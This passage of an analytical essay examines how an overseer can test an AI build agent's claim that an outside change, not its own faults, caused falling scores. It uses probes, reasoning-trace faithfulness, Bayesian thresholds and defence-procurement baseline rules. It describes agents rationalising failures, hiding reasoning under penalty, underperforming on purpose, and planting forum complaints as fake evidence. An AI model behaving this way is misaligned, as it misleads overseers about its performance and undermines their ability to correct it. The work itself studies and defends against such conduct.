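Cov is the covariance, a measure of how much two quantities vary together. The rational agent's score became 0.002, indistinguishable from zero, but the real models still over-reacted. The flaw doesn't explain the earlier finding of entrenchment either, because this kind of error lowers scores and the entrenchment scores were positive.

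The two studies may describe different situations. In the first, models mostly reasoned about information they already had, while in the second they kept receiving new data. A build agent might therefore grow more confident in its first guess while thinking about a failure, then abandon it too quickly when it opens another log.

Neither pattern reveals a motive, because an agent can entrench an unflattering belief as easily as a flattering one. The score can also miss a pattern that would reveal one, a consistent drift toward blaming outside causes. If an agent becomes 5 points more confident in an outside cause every time it thinks about a failure, whatever its starting belief, the slope is zero and the drift appears only in the constant. The overseer should therefore also check the average change. Suppose the agent's confidence in an outside cause rises from 55% to 70% on average as it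 reasons about its own failures, but stays near 55% when it reads the same logs as another agent's work. That would suggest that judging its own work is influencing its reasoning.

### When different priors look like motive

Even a consistent drift could be innocent, because the martingale property holds for what the agent itself expects, and those expectations may be wrong. If the registry in the numerical example never made builds harder, the agent will hear of other teams' failures only 30% of the time, and its confidence will fall from 60% to 45% on average. An overseer who knew the truth could have predicted this fall, even though the agent updated correctly on every piece of news.

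A similar problem arises when an agent judges reports of its own failures. Suppose a checker marks 90% of repairs correctly, whether or not they work, and the agent expects 80% of its repairs to work. If the checker reports a failure, the chance that the checker is wrong is:

(0.80 × 0.10) / (0.80 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.90) ≈ 31%

A report of success has only about a 3% chance of being wrong. An honest agent should therefore doubt bad news about ten times as much as good news. This difference follows from the agent's prior, the belief it held before the report arrived, even though it looks like motivated reasoning. The doubt is justified if the agent's record supports its 80% prior.

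The economist Michael Thaler designed an experiment that avoids this problem. In Thaler (2024), *The Fake News Effect*, people answered factual questions on politically charged subjects, such as the US murder rate at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. The procedure had three steps:

1. Each person gave a median guess, a number that they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below.
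2. They received a message saying that the answer was higher or lower than their guess. It came from one of two sources, chosen at random, one of which was always right and the other always wrong.
3. They estimated the chance that the message had come from the accurate source.

The message contains no information about whether the source is accurate. Someone who thinks "higher" and "lower" are equally likely to be true should expect both the accurate and the inaccurate source to say "higher" half the time, so a Bayesian would give the same estimate of the source's accuracy after either message. This holds whatever the person believed beforehand, because the message is always relative to their own guess. Someone who wants the answer to be higher, however, may trust "higher" more.

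Thaler's 2022 working paper reports a study of about 1,000 Americans. Supporters of a party rated messages favoring its position as 9 percentage points more likely to be accurate than messages opposing it. Ratings of messages on neutral subjects, such as the latitude of the center of the United States, fell in between.

In a companion experiment, *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (Thaler, 2024) found that people trusted good and bad news equally on subjects such as survival rates for childhood leukemia. But they rated messages that they had performed better than they expected as 8.5 points more likely to be accurate than messages that they had performed worse. A version of this test for AI agents should therefore use news about the agent's own results, since general good news might not reveal a bias.

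Nobody seems to have used this design on agents judging their own work, but it would be easy to adapt. After the build agent's last 50 jobs, the overseer asks it for a median guess of the average share of hidden tests that its repairs pass. Suppose it answers 71.3%. The agent then receives either a failure report, which puts the true figure below 71.3%, or a favorable report, which puts it above. It knows a coin toss decided whether the report came from a checker that is always right or one that is always wrong. An unmotivated agent should give each report a 50% chance of being accurate. If copies of the agent average 40% for the failure report and 60% for the favorable one, their confidence in their own ability can't explain the gap, because the guess already reflects that confidence.

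The test works only if the agent's guess is its real median. Suppose the agent habitually understates its expectations and thinks there is a 70% chance that the true figure is above its guess of 71.3%. It should then give the favorable report a 70% chance of being accurate and the failure report 30%. That 40-point gap would appear even if the agent had no motive to prefer either report. The overseer can check for this by asking other copies directly how likely the figure is to exceed the guess. Running the same procedure on a neutral quantity, such as the average size of the packages in the registry, would reveal any general tendency to believe reports of a higher figure.

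A model that recognizes the puzzle may calculate the right answer and still dismiss failure reports in its ordinary work. To make the test less obvious, the overseer could skip the question about probabilities and let the agent request a recheck of any report. If a recheck takes the same resources and is equally useful after good news and bad news, an agent that isn't reasoning toward a preferred outcome should request one about equally often after each.

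## What reasoning traces and internal activations reveal

An overseer who can't rerun the agent under different scores may still have two records of how the agent reached its explanation. One is the reasoning trace, the text that many models write while working towards an answer. The other is the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it reads and writes each token, though an overseer can't read these in a closed commercial model.

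### Who can recognise motivated reasoning

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, produced motivated reasoning in a small model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, by rewarding it for one behaviour and then giving it written principles that required the opposite. Five separate training runs each rewarded a different behaviour: complying with harmful requests, or preferring risky options, safe options, immediate rewards or delayed rewards. As training continued, the model broke the principles more often, and its reasoning increasingly twisted them to justify its behaviour.

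A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, recognised this fairly well. It rated the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (motivated), and one of the researchers rated 50 of the same examples. Their ratings matched in 27 cases and were within a point in 46. The researchers disagreed with a large share of the verdicts when they tried Llama 3 8B as the judge.

They also used Llama 3 8B as a monitor to judge whether answers obeyed the principles. As training went on, it more often caught a violation when it saw only the answer but approved the same answer after reading the reasoning. Gemini made this mistake in at most two of about 60 cases at any stage of training. These counts leave out violations that a monitor caught only because it read the reasoning, so they don't show that reading the trace does more harm than good. An OpenAI study summarised in *AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems*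 (2026) found that, in nearly all settings, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions.

The build agent's overseer could have a second model judge the registry claim with and without the trace. If the model accepts the claim only after reading the trace, the overseer should check the trace's argument against the logs. The second model would be at a disadvantage compared with Gemini, which could use written principles to determine which behaviour was right, because it would have no document establishing whether the registry is to blame.

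### A probe for answers that follow a hint

A probe is a small statistical model that predicts something from activations. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, trained probes to detect when a hint had changed a model's answer:

1. They asked a model a multiple-choice question and recorded its answer.
2. They asked again with a hint towards one option, and repeated this for every option. The hint was an expert's opinion, an answer already filled in as the model's own, or a formatting tag that marked one option as correct.
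3. They labelled a response "motivated" if the model switched to the hinted option, "resistant" if it kept a different answer, and "aligned" if it had chosen the hinted option without the hint.
4. They used keywords to remove responses whose reasoning mentioned the expert or the tag.
5. They trained one probe on activations from just before the reasoning began and another on activations from its end.

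The experiment covered three small models and four sets of questions. For comparison, GPT-5-nano read the whole exchange, including the hint and the reasoning, and judged whether the hint had changed the answer. Motivated responses are hard to tell from aligned ones because both end at the hinted option. The early probe distinguished them about as well as GPT-5-nano, even though the model had not yet written any reasoning. The later probe did better than GPT-5-nano, clearly for Qwen-3-8B and Gemma-3-4B and slightly for Llama-3.1-8B.

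In a broader test, the early probe had to distinguish motivated responses from all others. Its AUROC, the share of random pairs it ranked correctly, was between 65% and 82%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The probes had an advantage in this comparison because they learned from thousands of labelled examples of the same kind, while GPT-5-nano had only written instructions. A larger or specially trained text monitor might close the gap. The probes also faced an easy test of generalisation, because the new test questions came from the same question set, with the same model and type of hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin say that researchers still need to test whether the results carry over to other tasks and less explicit influences.

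### From hints to excuses

A hint resembles a wish to excuse failure because both can push a model towards a particular answer while its reasoning gives a plausible argument for it. The labels also follow the same logic as the definition of a motivated revision. For the build agent, the low score would correspond to the hint, and the diagnosis it would have given after a good score would correspond to the unhinted answer.

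But a hint gives the model an answer, whereas an agent with a low score would have to work out for itself which explanation excuses it. A probe that detects a conflict between a supplied answer and the model's own might miss this. A model also gains nothing by following a hint, and doing so can be sensible because an expert's opinion is evidence, so the "motivated" label covers reasonable deference as well as rationalisation.

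No one appears to have trained a probe on baseline revisions. The best available evidence on whether a probe trained on hinted problems would work there comes from *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026), which tested such probes on reasoning that human annotators had labelled unfaithful, meaning that it did not produce the answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on hinted maths problems had an average AUROC of 62% when the model's answer was wrong, and were not clearly better than chance when the answer was right. The same kind of probe failed for Qwen-2.5-7B, although one trained on hinted logic questions had some success.

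Angdembay and colleagues also trained probes on examples in which they told the model to justify a given answer. These probes worked well on new examples of the same kind, but their AUROC averaged only 43% on Llama's wrong answers. If an overseer trained a probe on copies of the build agent that had been told to write excuses, the probe might therefore detect only excuses that an agent was told to write.

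Better training data would come from copies of the agent that see the same logs but different scores, with each example labelled by whether the diagnosis changed. Some labels would still be wrong, because answers also change by chance. When Angdembay and colleagues gave the model another attempt without the hint, it solved 59% of the problems it had apparently needed the hint to solve.

General-purpose tools that translate activations into words avoid the need for such training data, but they have done poorly at finding causes. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on behaviour that arose naturally. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the output of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two values from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

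Claude Opus 4.8 predicted whether edits like this would change Gemma's behaviour. Across 1,294 predictions, it did no better with any of the tools than with the transcript alone. The tools' output usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but almost never connected them.

Karvonen and colleagues also trained two small models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did after training on the same data, so there was no sign that a model has special knowledge of what causes its behaviour. Asking the build agent why it blamed the registry may reveal little that another model couldn't infer.

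### What the reasoning text leaves out

A reasoning trace is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer, and many are not. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that models that used a hint often disclosed it less than 20% of the time. Faithfulness varies widely between models, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% in a test of 12 open-weight models cited in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026).

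The way information reaches a model also matters. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, asked 15 open-weight models for advice on contested questions, such as how to vote on resettling refugees. The models also received information about the user's leanings, either in the user's message or through a tool, as a plain summary or as raw material such as emails or browsing history.

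The researchers then checked how often the reasoning behind answers that matched the user's leanings included a decision to tailor them. For all 15 models, this was less common when the information came through a tool than in a message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. It was also less common when the models received raw material instead of a summary. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between tool and message by at most 7 points.

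Only about half of all answers matched the user's leanings, so some of the matches may have been coincidences, with no decision for the trace to record. Still, the build agent learns its score from test logs that a tool returns, and the models disclosed least in that situation. If its trace never mentions the score, that is only weak evidence that the score had no influence.

Unfaithful reasoning is also harder to spot when the conclusion is wrong. In tests by Angdembay and colleagues, a model that read the traces detected unfaithful reasoning with an AUROC of 83% when the answer was right and 68% when it was wrong, and 69% of the unfaithful reasoning accompanied wrong answers. A trace is therefore least reliable when the agent has misdiagnosed its failures, which is when the overseer most needs help.

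Even a faithful reasoning trace can mislead because, as Howe and Carroll point out, a model may accurately record reasoning that was slanted towards a preferred conclusion.

### Conclusions that come before the reasoning

A model's written reasoning can justify a decision that was settled before the reasoning began. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied how two small models decide whether to use a tool. A probe could predict the decision with an AUROC above 90% before the models had written any reasoning. The researchers then altered the activations to push the models towards using a tool. In one set of tests, this changed Qwen3-4B's decision in 62 of 100 cases. Two AI judges agreed on how to classify 58 of these, and in 53 of those 58 they found that the model had invented facts or user wishes to support the new decision.

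In one case, a user asked the model to play a song, but the only available tool controlled the volume. The unaltered model replied that it couldn't play the song, while the altered model produced reasoning that led it to set the volume to 100. This shows that a model can produce an argument for a conclusion imposed from outside, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

Whether a model's answer can be read from its activations before it appears in the text seems to depend on the task. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that on questions that mainly required recall, a probe could predict a large model's final answer from the start, long before the text revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, the probe's accuracy and the text's usefulness for predicting the answer rose more closely together. Second thoughts and sudden realisations were about half as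 common per step when the probe showed high confidence throughout, so they usually seem to reflect real uncertainty.

*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that five models wrote 41% to 52% of their reasoning after first reaching their final answer. But *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) checked a medical model and found no sign that it had chosen its answer before reasoning.

An early conclusion can be a good one. When Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence, the model kept 97% of its accuracy on the recall questions with 68% less text. The build agent might recognise a registry error at once and then write a sound explanation of it. A probe that detects the early conclusion can't distinguish that explanation from an excuse.

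A motivated explanation can also be true. Mirtaheri and Belkin gave hints towards every option, including the correct one, so they counted a model as motivated even when it switched from a wrong answer to the right one. Every final answer was correct in the hinted examples that Angdembay and colleagues used for training. A probe trained on such labels can predict them perfectly without showing whether the registry made builds harder.

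### How much weight to give this evidence

Suppose that one in five of the build agent's revisions is motivated. Suppose also that a motivated agent admits its motive in 20% of its traces, while an unmotivated one appears to do so in 1%. The table shows how different findings would change the overseer's estimate. (The probe rows assume that scores follow bell curves of equal width and that the alarm is equally accurate for motivated and unmotivated cases.)

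| Finding | Chance that the revision is motivated |
| --- | --- |
| Before looking | 20% |
| Alarm from a probe with an AUROC of 82% | 42% |
| Alarm from a probe with an AUROC of 65% | 28% |
| Alarm from a probe with an AUROC of 62%, as in the transfer test | 26% |
| Admission in the trace | 83% |
| No admission in the trace | 17% |

A probe alarm justifies a more direct test, such as showing copies of the agent different scores, but it is too weak to support an accusation. Nobody knows whether a probe would reach even the lowest of these figures on baseline revisions.

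An admission in a reasoning trace should carry much more weight than the absence of one. The agents that used George's appointment as an excuse stated their real reason in their traces, and research agents sometimes wrote down a serious flaw, then reported the result anyway. An overseer who read only the final reports would have missed both.

A trace can also point to facts that the overseer can check elsewhere, such as when the agent first read the registry notice or whether it considered a one-line fix.

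None of this should change the baseline, which should stay at the frozen reference's 74% even if the agent writes in its trace that it wanted to look better. Punishing the agent for what it writes while reasoning could make future traces less useful, since Howe and Carroll cite research in which such penalties taught models to hide their reasoning.

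## Rules for accepting or refusing a new baseline

The build agent's request is itself a piece of evidence, but a weak one. Suppose that a regime shift lies behind only 5% of an agent's bad runs. The agent blames a shift in 90% of the runs where there was one, but also in 60% of the runs where there wasn't. Its claim is then 1.5 times as likely when it is true, and Bayes' rule gives:

odds of a shift = (0.05 / 0.95) × (0.90 / 0.60) ≈ 0.079

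That is a probability of about 7%, so the claim has barely changed the overseer's estimate.

Now suppose the overseer searches other teams' builds for the same error. The search finds it 60% of the time after a real shift and 5% of the time otherwise, so a match is twelve times as likely after a real shift. A match raises the odds of a real shift to 0.95, a probability of about 49%. Finding nothing lowers the probability to about 3%.

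The result depends heavily on the starting figure:

| Chance of a shift beforehand | After the agent's claim | After a match in other teams' builds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 7% | 49% |
| 20% | 27% | 82% |
| 50% | 60% | 95% |

These inputs are all invented, but an overseer can estimate them from past bad runs whose causes are now known. The overseer shouldn't use the 47% of build failures that Huang and colleagues classified as unrelated to the patch, because that figure counts single failures, including brief outages and unreliable tests, and a regime shift has to last. The overseer also shouldn't count the same information twice. If the agent blamed the registry because it had read about the other teams' failures, its claim adds no evidence beyond the search.

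### Setting the threshold

Whether 49% is enough depends on the costs of being wrong. Let A be the extra cost of accepting a false claim, R the extra cost of refusing a true one, and p the probability that the claim is true. Accepting then costs (1 − p) × A on average and refusing costs p × R, so accepting is cheaper when:

p > A / (A + R)

Suppose the overseer reviews baselines every 900 jobs and each failed build takes up an hour of someone's time. If the agent alone caused the 18-point drop, accepting 62% leaves the fault in place for 900 jobs and wastes 162 hours. Refusing a true claim sends an engineer on a 40-hour search for a fault that doesn't exist. Accepting therefore wastes less time on average only if the probability that the claim is true exceeds 162 / 202, or 80%, and 49% is well below that. If each failed build took up ten hours, the threshold would be 98%.

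The overseer can also postpone the decision and investigate further. At 49%, refusing would waste about 19 hours on average, so a test that settled the question would be worth up to 19 hours of work. Rerunning a frozen reference may well take less work than that, since it uses mostly machine time.

The threshold is lower when a wrong acceptance does less harm. If the new baseline expires after 100 jobs, the mistake loses 18 hours instead of 162, and the threshold drops to 31%. An overseer who is 49% confident could then reasonably accept a temporary revision while refusing a permanent one.

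### Keeping the original baseline in view

An accepted baseline should apply only to later jobs, as Mullally and Rossi proposed for funds. Since a real shift usually begins before anyone accepts it, the overseer should also report each result against both the original and the current baseline.

Two baselines also protect against a series of small reductions. An agent could ask for 76%, then 72%, then 68%, and each request would look modest compared with the previous one.

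US defence procurement had this problem with costs. The Nunn-McCurdy Act of 1982 requires the Defense Department to notify Congress when the cost per unit of a major weapons program rises too far above its baseline. Until 2006, the department compared costs only with the latest baseline, which it could revise. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits spending for Congress, examined the practice in GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2005). It found that each revision "resets the measurement of cost growth to zero", as these figures from the 2003 reports show:

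| Program | Change in unit cost since the latest baseline | Change since the original baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| F/A-22 fighter | −0.3% in 4 months | +72% in 143 months |
| Marine Corps H-1 helicopter upgrade | −1.0% in 20 months | +102% in 87 months |
| V-22 aircraft | +6.0% in 20 months | +132% in 212 months |
| Javelin anti-tank weapon | +4.1% in 34 months | +208% in 174 months |

The department had revised the F/A-22's baseline 14 times. Of the 81 programs it reported on in 2003, 49 had gone through more than one revision.

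In January 2006 Congress added a comparison with the original baseline. The U.S. Code's *Title 10* now sets two levels of breach, and a program commits one if it crosses either line in a column:

| Growth in unit cost over | Significant breach | Critical breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The current baseline | 15% | 25% |
| The original baseline | 30% | 50% |

According to a Department of Defense definition, the rule was changed to stop programs from revising their baselines just before they reached 15%. *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2016), by the Congressional Research Service, reports that eleven programs not in breach under the old rule were immediately in significant breach under the new one.

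The Defense Department may replace a program's original baseline only after a critical breach, and the U.S. Code requires it to give Congress its reasons. But Congress also granted a one-time reset to programs that were already more than 50% over their original baselines in January 2006. Their current baselines became the "original" ones for the purpose of the thresholds. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Resetting the Baseline* reported that the F-22A and the Global Hawk drone both exceeded their first baselines by more than 50% without counting as breaches. Their reports to Congress still had to show the first baseline, so the cost growth remained visible.

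A build agent's overseer could copy this structure by ordering a full review of any revision that would put the baseline more than 5 points below the current one or 10 points below the original. The slide from 80% to 68% would trigger a review at its third step. (The 5 and 10 are arbitrary, and nobody seems to have tested such limits on agents.)

An original baseline may itself have been wrong. The Congressional Research Service notes that officials and analysts have argued for decades that unrealistically low first estimates are a main cause of later overruns. A program that starts with such an estimate will look bad however well its managers do afterwards. The build agent would have the same problem if its true success rate had been 75.5% all along. A breach should therefore lead to an investigation before anyone judges performance.

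After a critical breach, the Secretary of Defense must find the root cause and must end the program unless he certifies, among other things, that it is essential and that a cost office separate from the program considers the new estimate reasonable. GAO's *National Security Snapshot* (2026) reports that when the Sentinel missile program breached the threshold in 2024, the department withdrew the program's development approval and baselines, and the Air Force began restructuring it.

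The Nunn-McCurdy Act has done more to reveal cost growth than to stop it. The watchdog group POGO complains in *Amend Nunn-McCurdy Act to Improve Defense Acquisition Oversight* that breaches rarely lead to cancellation. By the Congressional Research Service's count, the Defense Department ended only two programs after a critical breach between 2009, when the termination rule was introduced, and 2016. Breaches fell from about six a year in 2007–2010 to about two a year in 2011–2015, but few analysts credited the law.

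### Settling the metric and the evidence beforehand

Before the agent requests a new baseline, the overseer should write down how to measure performance and what evidence would justify the change. Otherwise the agent can look for a metric or source that happens to support its request.

Fixed percentages alone don't prevent this. From 1995, Defense Department policy excluded cost growth from smaller orders or added capabilities. GAO calculated that without these exclusions, 25 programs instead of 17 would have reported breaches in fiscal years 2001 to 2003, and the number with growth above 25% would have risen from 10 to 19. Managers can also change the program to suit the metric. The manager of a Marine Corps attack helicopter program reportedly said it had cut its planned purchase from 105 aircraft to 58 "to avoid a critical Nunn-McCurdy breach".

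But if nobody may adjust a metric, a program can be penalized for something that isn't its fault. The department once cut its order for a small bomb from 24,000 to 12,600 because it expected to need fewer. The price of each bomb fell from $24,000 to $23,000, but the official unit cost rose by 17%, a significant breach, because it includes development costs, which were now spread over fewer bombs. In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2012, Congress softened the consequences of critical breaches that arise this way. The exception applies only if, without the smaller order, unit cost would have grown by no more than 5% over the current baseline, or 10% over the original. The department must also show that rising costs, delays or technical problems didn't prompt the cut.

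An overseer who discovers a flaw in the metric can similarly correct the metric for future jobs, recalculate the old results, and publish both versions. Recalculating matters even more if the agent chose when to point out the flaw.

The evidence should come from outside the agent. In Park and Choi's website experiment, a signup count that the agent couldn't change was far more reliable than the agent's own report. The operator can also make the agent's evidence more reliable by having tools return explicit errors, since the model in the tool-failure experiments reported those honestly.

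Outside evidence can be missing or duplicated. A registry may change its interface without recording the change, which would leave an honest agent with nothing to cite. An overseer should therefore treat a missing record as weak evidence against the agent's claim, like the failed search that lowered the probability from 7% to 3%. Complaints from ten teams may all repeat one forum post, so the overseer should trace agreeing sources to their origins before counting them separately.

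### Predictions and expiry dates

The agent should have to name a result that would count against its explanation, because an explanation that fits any result is useless for setting a baseline. "I will succeed on 62% of the next 50 jobs" is a poor prediction because the agent could make it come true by working less carefully. A better prediction distinguishes the registry from other possible causes. If the registry caused the failures, builds that don't use the changed interface should succeed as often as before. The agent could still fail selectively on the builds that do use it, but running the frozen reference on the same builds can expose that.

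The new baseline should also expire unless someone renews it on fresh evidence, because registries recover and agents learn to work with new interfaces. This requires repeated testing, and a busy overseer may start renewing revisions without checking the evidence. Reverting to the old baseline by default helps keep neglect from making a temporary allowance permanent.

*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that applies rules of this kind to its beliefs about the world. Each belief has the form "if condition C holds, action A will produce result Y". A surprising result can suggest a belief but can't confirm it. Before running an experiment, the system fixes which results would support the belief and which would refute it. It takes the results from the environment's output, never from the agent's summary. In most of the tests, a belief could guide the agent's actions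 only after gaining support in at least two tasks and with at least two objects. At least one of the supporting results had to come from a decision that the belief hadn't influenced. If counterexamples appear later, the system narrows, suspends or removes the belief.

One test used a small grid world with two rooms, a locked door and three keys. The agent had 24 steps to reach the far room and lift a box. A blue key opened the door for the first 20 rounds. Then, without any announcement, only a green key worked. (A red key that matched the door never did.) Two of the three versions also had a hidden rule. The comparison agent ran on the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, but couldn't use learned rules:

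| Hidden rule | EvoBelief, before the switch | EvoBelief, after | Comparison, before | Comparison, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The box lifts only with the door shut and hands empty | 61.7% | 95.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The unlocked door needs a second, empty-handed push | 78.3% | 81.7% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| None | 83.3% | 78.3% | 48.3% | 50.0% |

The researchers had used the first two sets of rounds while building the system. On new layouts of those two versions, EvoBelief succeeded in 63.3% of rounds before the switch and 75.8% after it, while the comparison agent succeeded in 2.5% and then none. EvoBelief had spent many of the early rounds on experiments, so its higher success after the switch doesn't mean that the green key made the task easier.

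In one series, the blue-key rule failed in rounds 21 and 22, and the agent stopped relying on it. The agent succeeded again in round 24, and by round 26 it had tested and adopted a green-key rule. An overseer who had based a new baseline on rounds 21 to 23 would have set it at zero just before the agent recovered.

Requiring repeated support made little difference here. When Wang and colleagues let the agent act on a rule after a single supporting result, success was 68.3% instead of 69.6%, which they report as a null result. The same action always has the same effect in this world, so one good observation is nearly enough. Removing experiments had a much larger effect, reducing success from 79.2% to 0.4%. Builds fail partly by chance, and for such settings the researchers recommend statistical tests instead of simple counts.

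EvoBelief also had no reason to prefer one key to another. Its results suggest that tested beliefs help an agent cope with a hidden change, but can't show whether the same tests would stop an agent from excusing its own failures.

### Revising upwards

If the environment becomes easier, the baseline should rise, under the same standard of evidence used to lower it when the environment becomes harder. Otherwise an agent can have its baseline lowered whenever conditions worsen and still take credit for better results whenever they improve. Nunn-McCurdy is not a model for this rule because its thresholds apply only to cost increases.

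An agent may learn to hold back if doing well raises its baseline. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Workers who expect a good month to raise their quota have a reason to avoid good months. The overseer can reduce this effect by raising the baseline only when the frozen reference does better. Any increase then reflects easier jobs, and the agent's own improvements still count in its favor.

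### The build agent's request from start to finish

Before the first job, the overseer writes down the rules. Performance means the share of repairs that pass a hidden set of tests. Lowering the baseline requires both a dated change in the registry's own records and a measured drop in the frozen reference's performance. Any new baseline lasts for 100 jobs.

After job 200, the CUSUM score is 4.25, just over its threshold of 4.2, and the agent asks for a new baseline of 62%. The registry's log shows an interface change at job 150, and other teams report the same error. If these findings together are twelve times as likely with a shift as without one, they and the agent's claim raise the probability of a shift from 5% to 49%.

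That would justify a temporary revision under the assumptions made earlier. But the evidence so far doesn't show how large the change is, and the 62% baseline the agent requested is just its recent score. The overseer keeps the 80% baseline for now and runs copies of the frozen reference on 770 jobs in each environment, in parallel so that they finish before job 201. The reference scores 74% in the new environment, with a margin of error of about 3 points, which rules out both the old baseline and the requested one.

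From job 201 the baseline is 74%. The agent's results appear against both standards:

| Jobs | Successes | Expected at 80% | Expected at 74% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 151–200 | 31 | 40 | 37 |
| 201–300 | 62 | 80 | 74 |

The new baseline doesn't officially cover jobs 151 to 200, but the last column shows that the registry change could fairly excuse three of the nine missing successes.

Suppose the agent still claims that the registry explains the entire drop. The overseer asks for a prediction. About 60% of builds don't use the changed interface, so if the agent is right, it should still succeed on 80% of those, or 48 of the 60 such builds in jobs 201 to 300. It succeeds on 41. If its success rate on those builds were still 80%, it would get 41 or fewer only about 2% of the time. The operators now have good reason to look for a fault in the agent, starting with recent updates to its harness.

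The new baseline expires at job 300. By then a competent agent has had 150 jobs to learn the interface, so the overseer describes the interface to the reference and runs the reference again. If the reference scores 78%, the baseline should rise to 78%, even though the agent never asked for an increase. Confirming a gain of 4 points would take about 1,800 runs with the description and 1,800 without it. The overseer could reasonably renew the 74% baseline for another 100 jobs while those runs finish.

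The agent requested a baseline that was 12 points too low. This mistake doesn't affect the baseline, but it goes on the agent's record, which the overseer will use to decide how much to trust its next claim. The tests that vary the score and the stakes check whether the mistake was motivated.

### Gaming and silence

An agent that learns from the overseer's decisions may learn to satisfy the rules without becoming more honest. In the opening calculation, the worst it can do with its words alone is claim a shift after every bad run. Its claim then carries no information, and a match in other teams' builds raises the probability to 39% instead of 49%, but the frozen reference's score doesn't change. Most of the protection therefore comes from measurements that don't depend on the agent's honesty.

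The agent could do more harm by interfering with the measurements. It might post complaints on the registry's public forum that the overseer would later count as outside evidence, or fail on purpose when a build uses the new interface. Ignoring complaints that can't be traced to another team keeps the agent's own posts from counting as evidence, and choosing at random which jobs the reference repeats makes selective failure harder to hide. Someone will probably find a gap in any fixed list of rules, as the helicopter program did. The rules should therefore be reviewed from time to time, but between requests, so that no rule change depends on the outcome of a request.

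Strict rules may also discourage honest reports. Suppose repeated refusals make the agent half as likely to claim a shift, whether or not there was one. Each claim is then as informative as before, but the agent reports only 45% of real shifts instead of 90%. Many agents already fail to notice such changes, so the overseer needs the reports they do make.

The rules should separate reporting a change from requesting a new baseline. An agent should be able to report a change without proof or penalty, and the report's only effect should be to start a check. EvoBelief treats new beliefs similarly, letting an untested belief prompt an experiment but not guide the agent's ordinary work. Some evidence also suggests that agents respond to a clear invitation to report. Codex's checks missed far fewer failures after Cao and colleagues explained that only a broken check would call it back. That experiment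 concerned faults in programs, and an agent might respond less well when its own record is at stake.

If reports carry no penalty, an agent may send one after every failure and use up the time available for checks. The overseer can use the accuracy of the agent's earlier reports to decide which to check first, and can give priority to warnings that arrive before results get worse.
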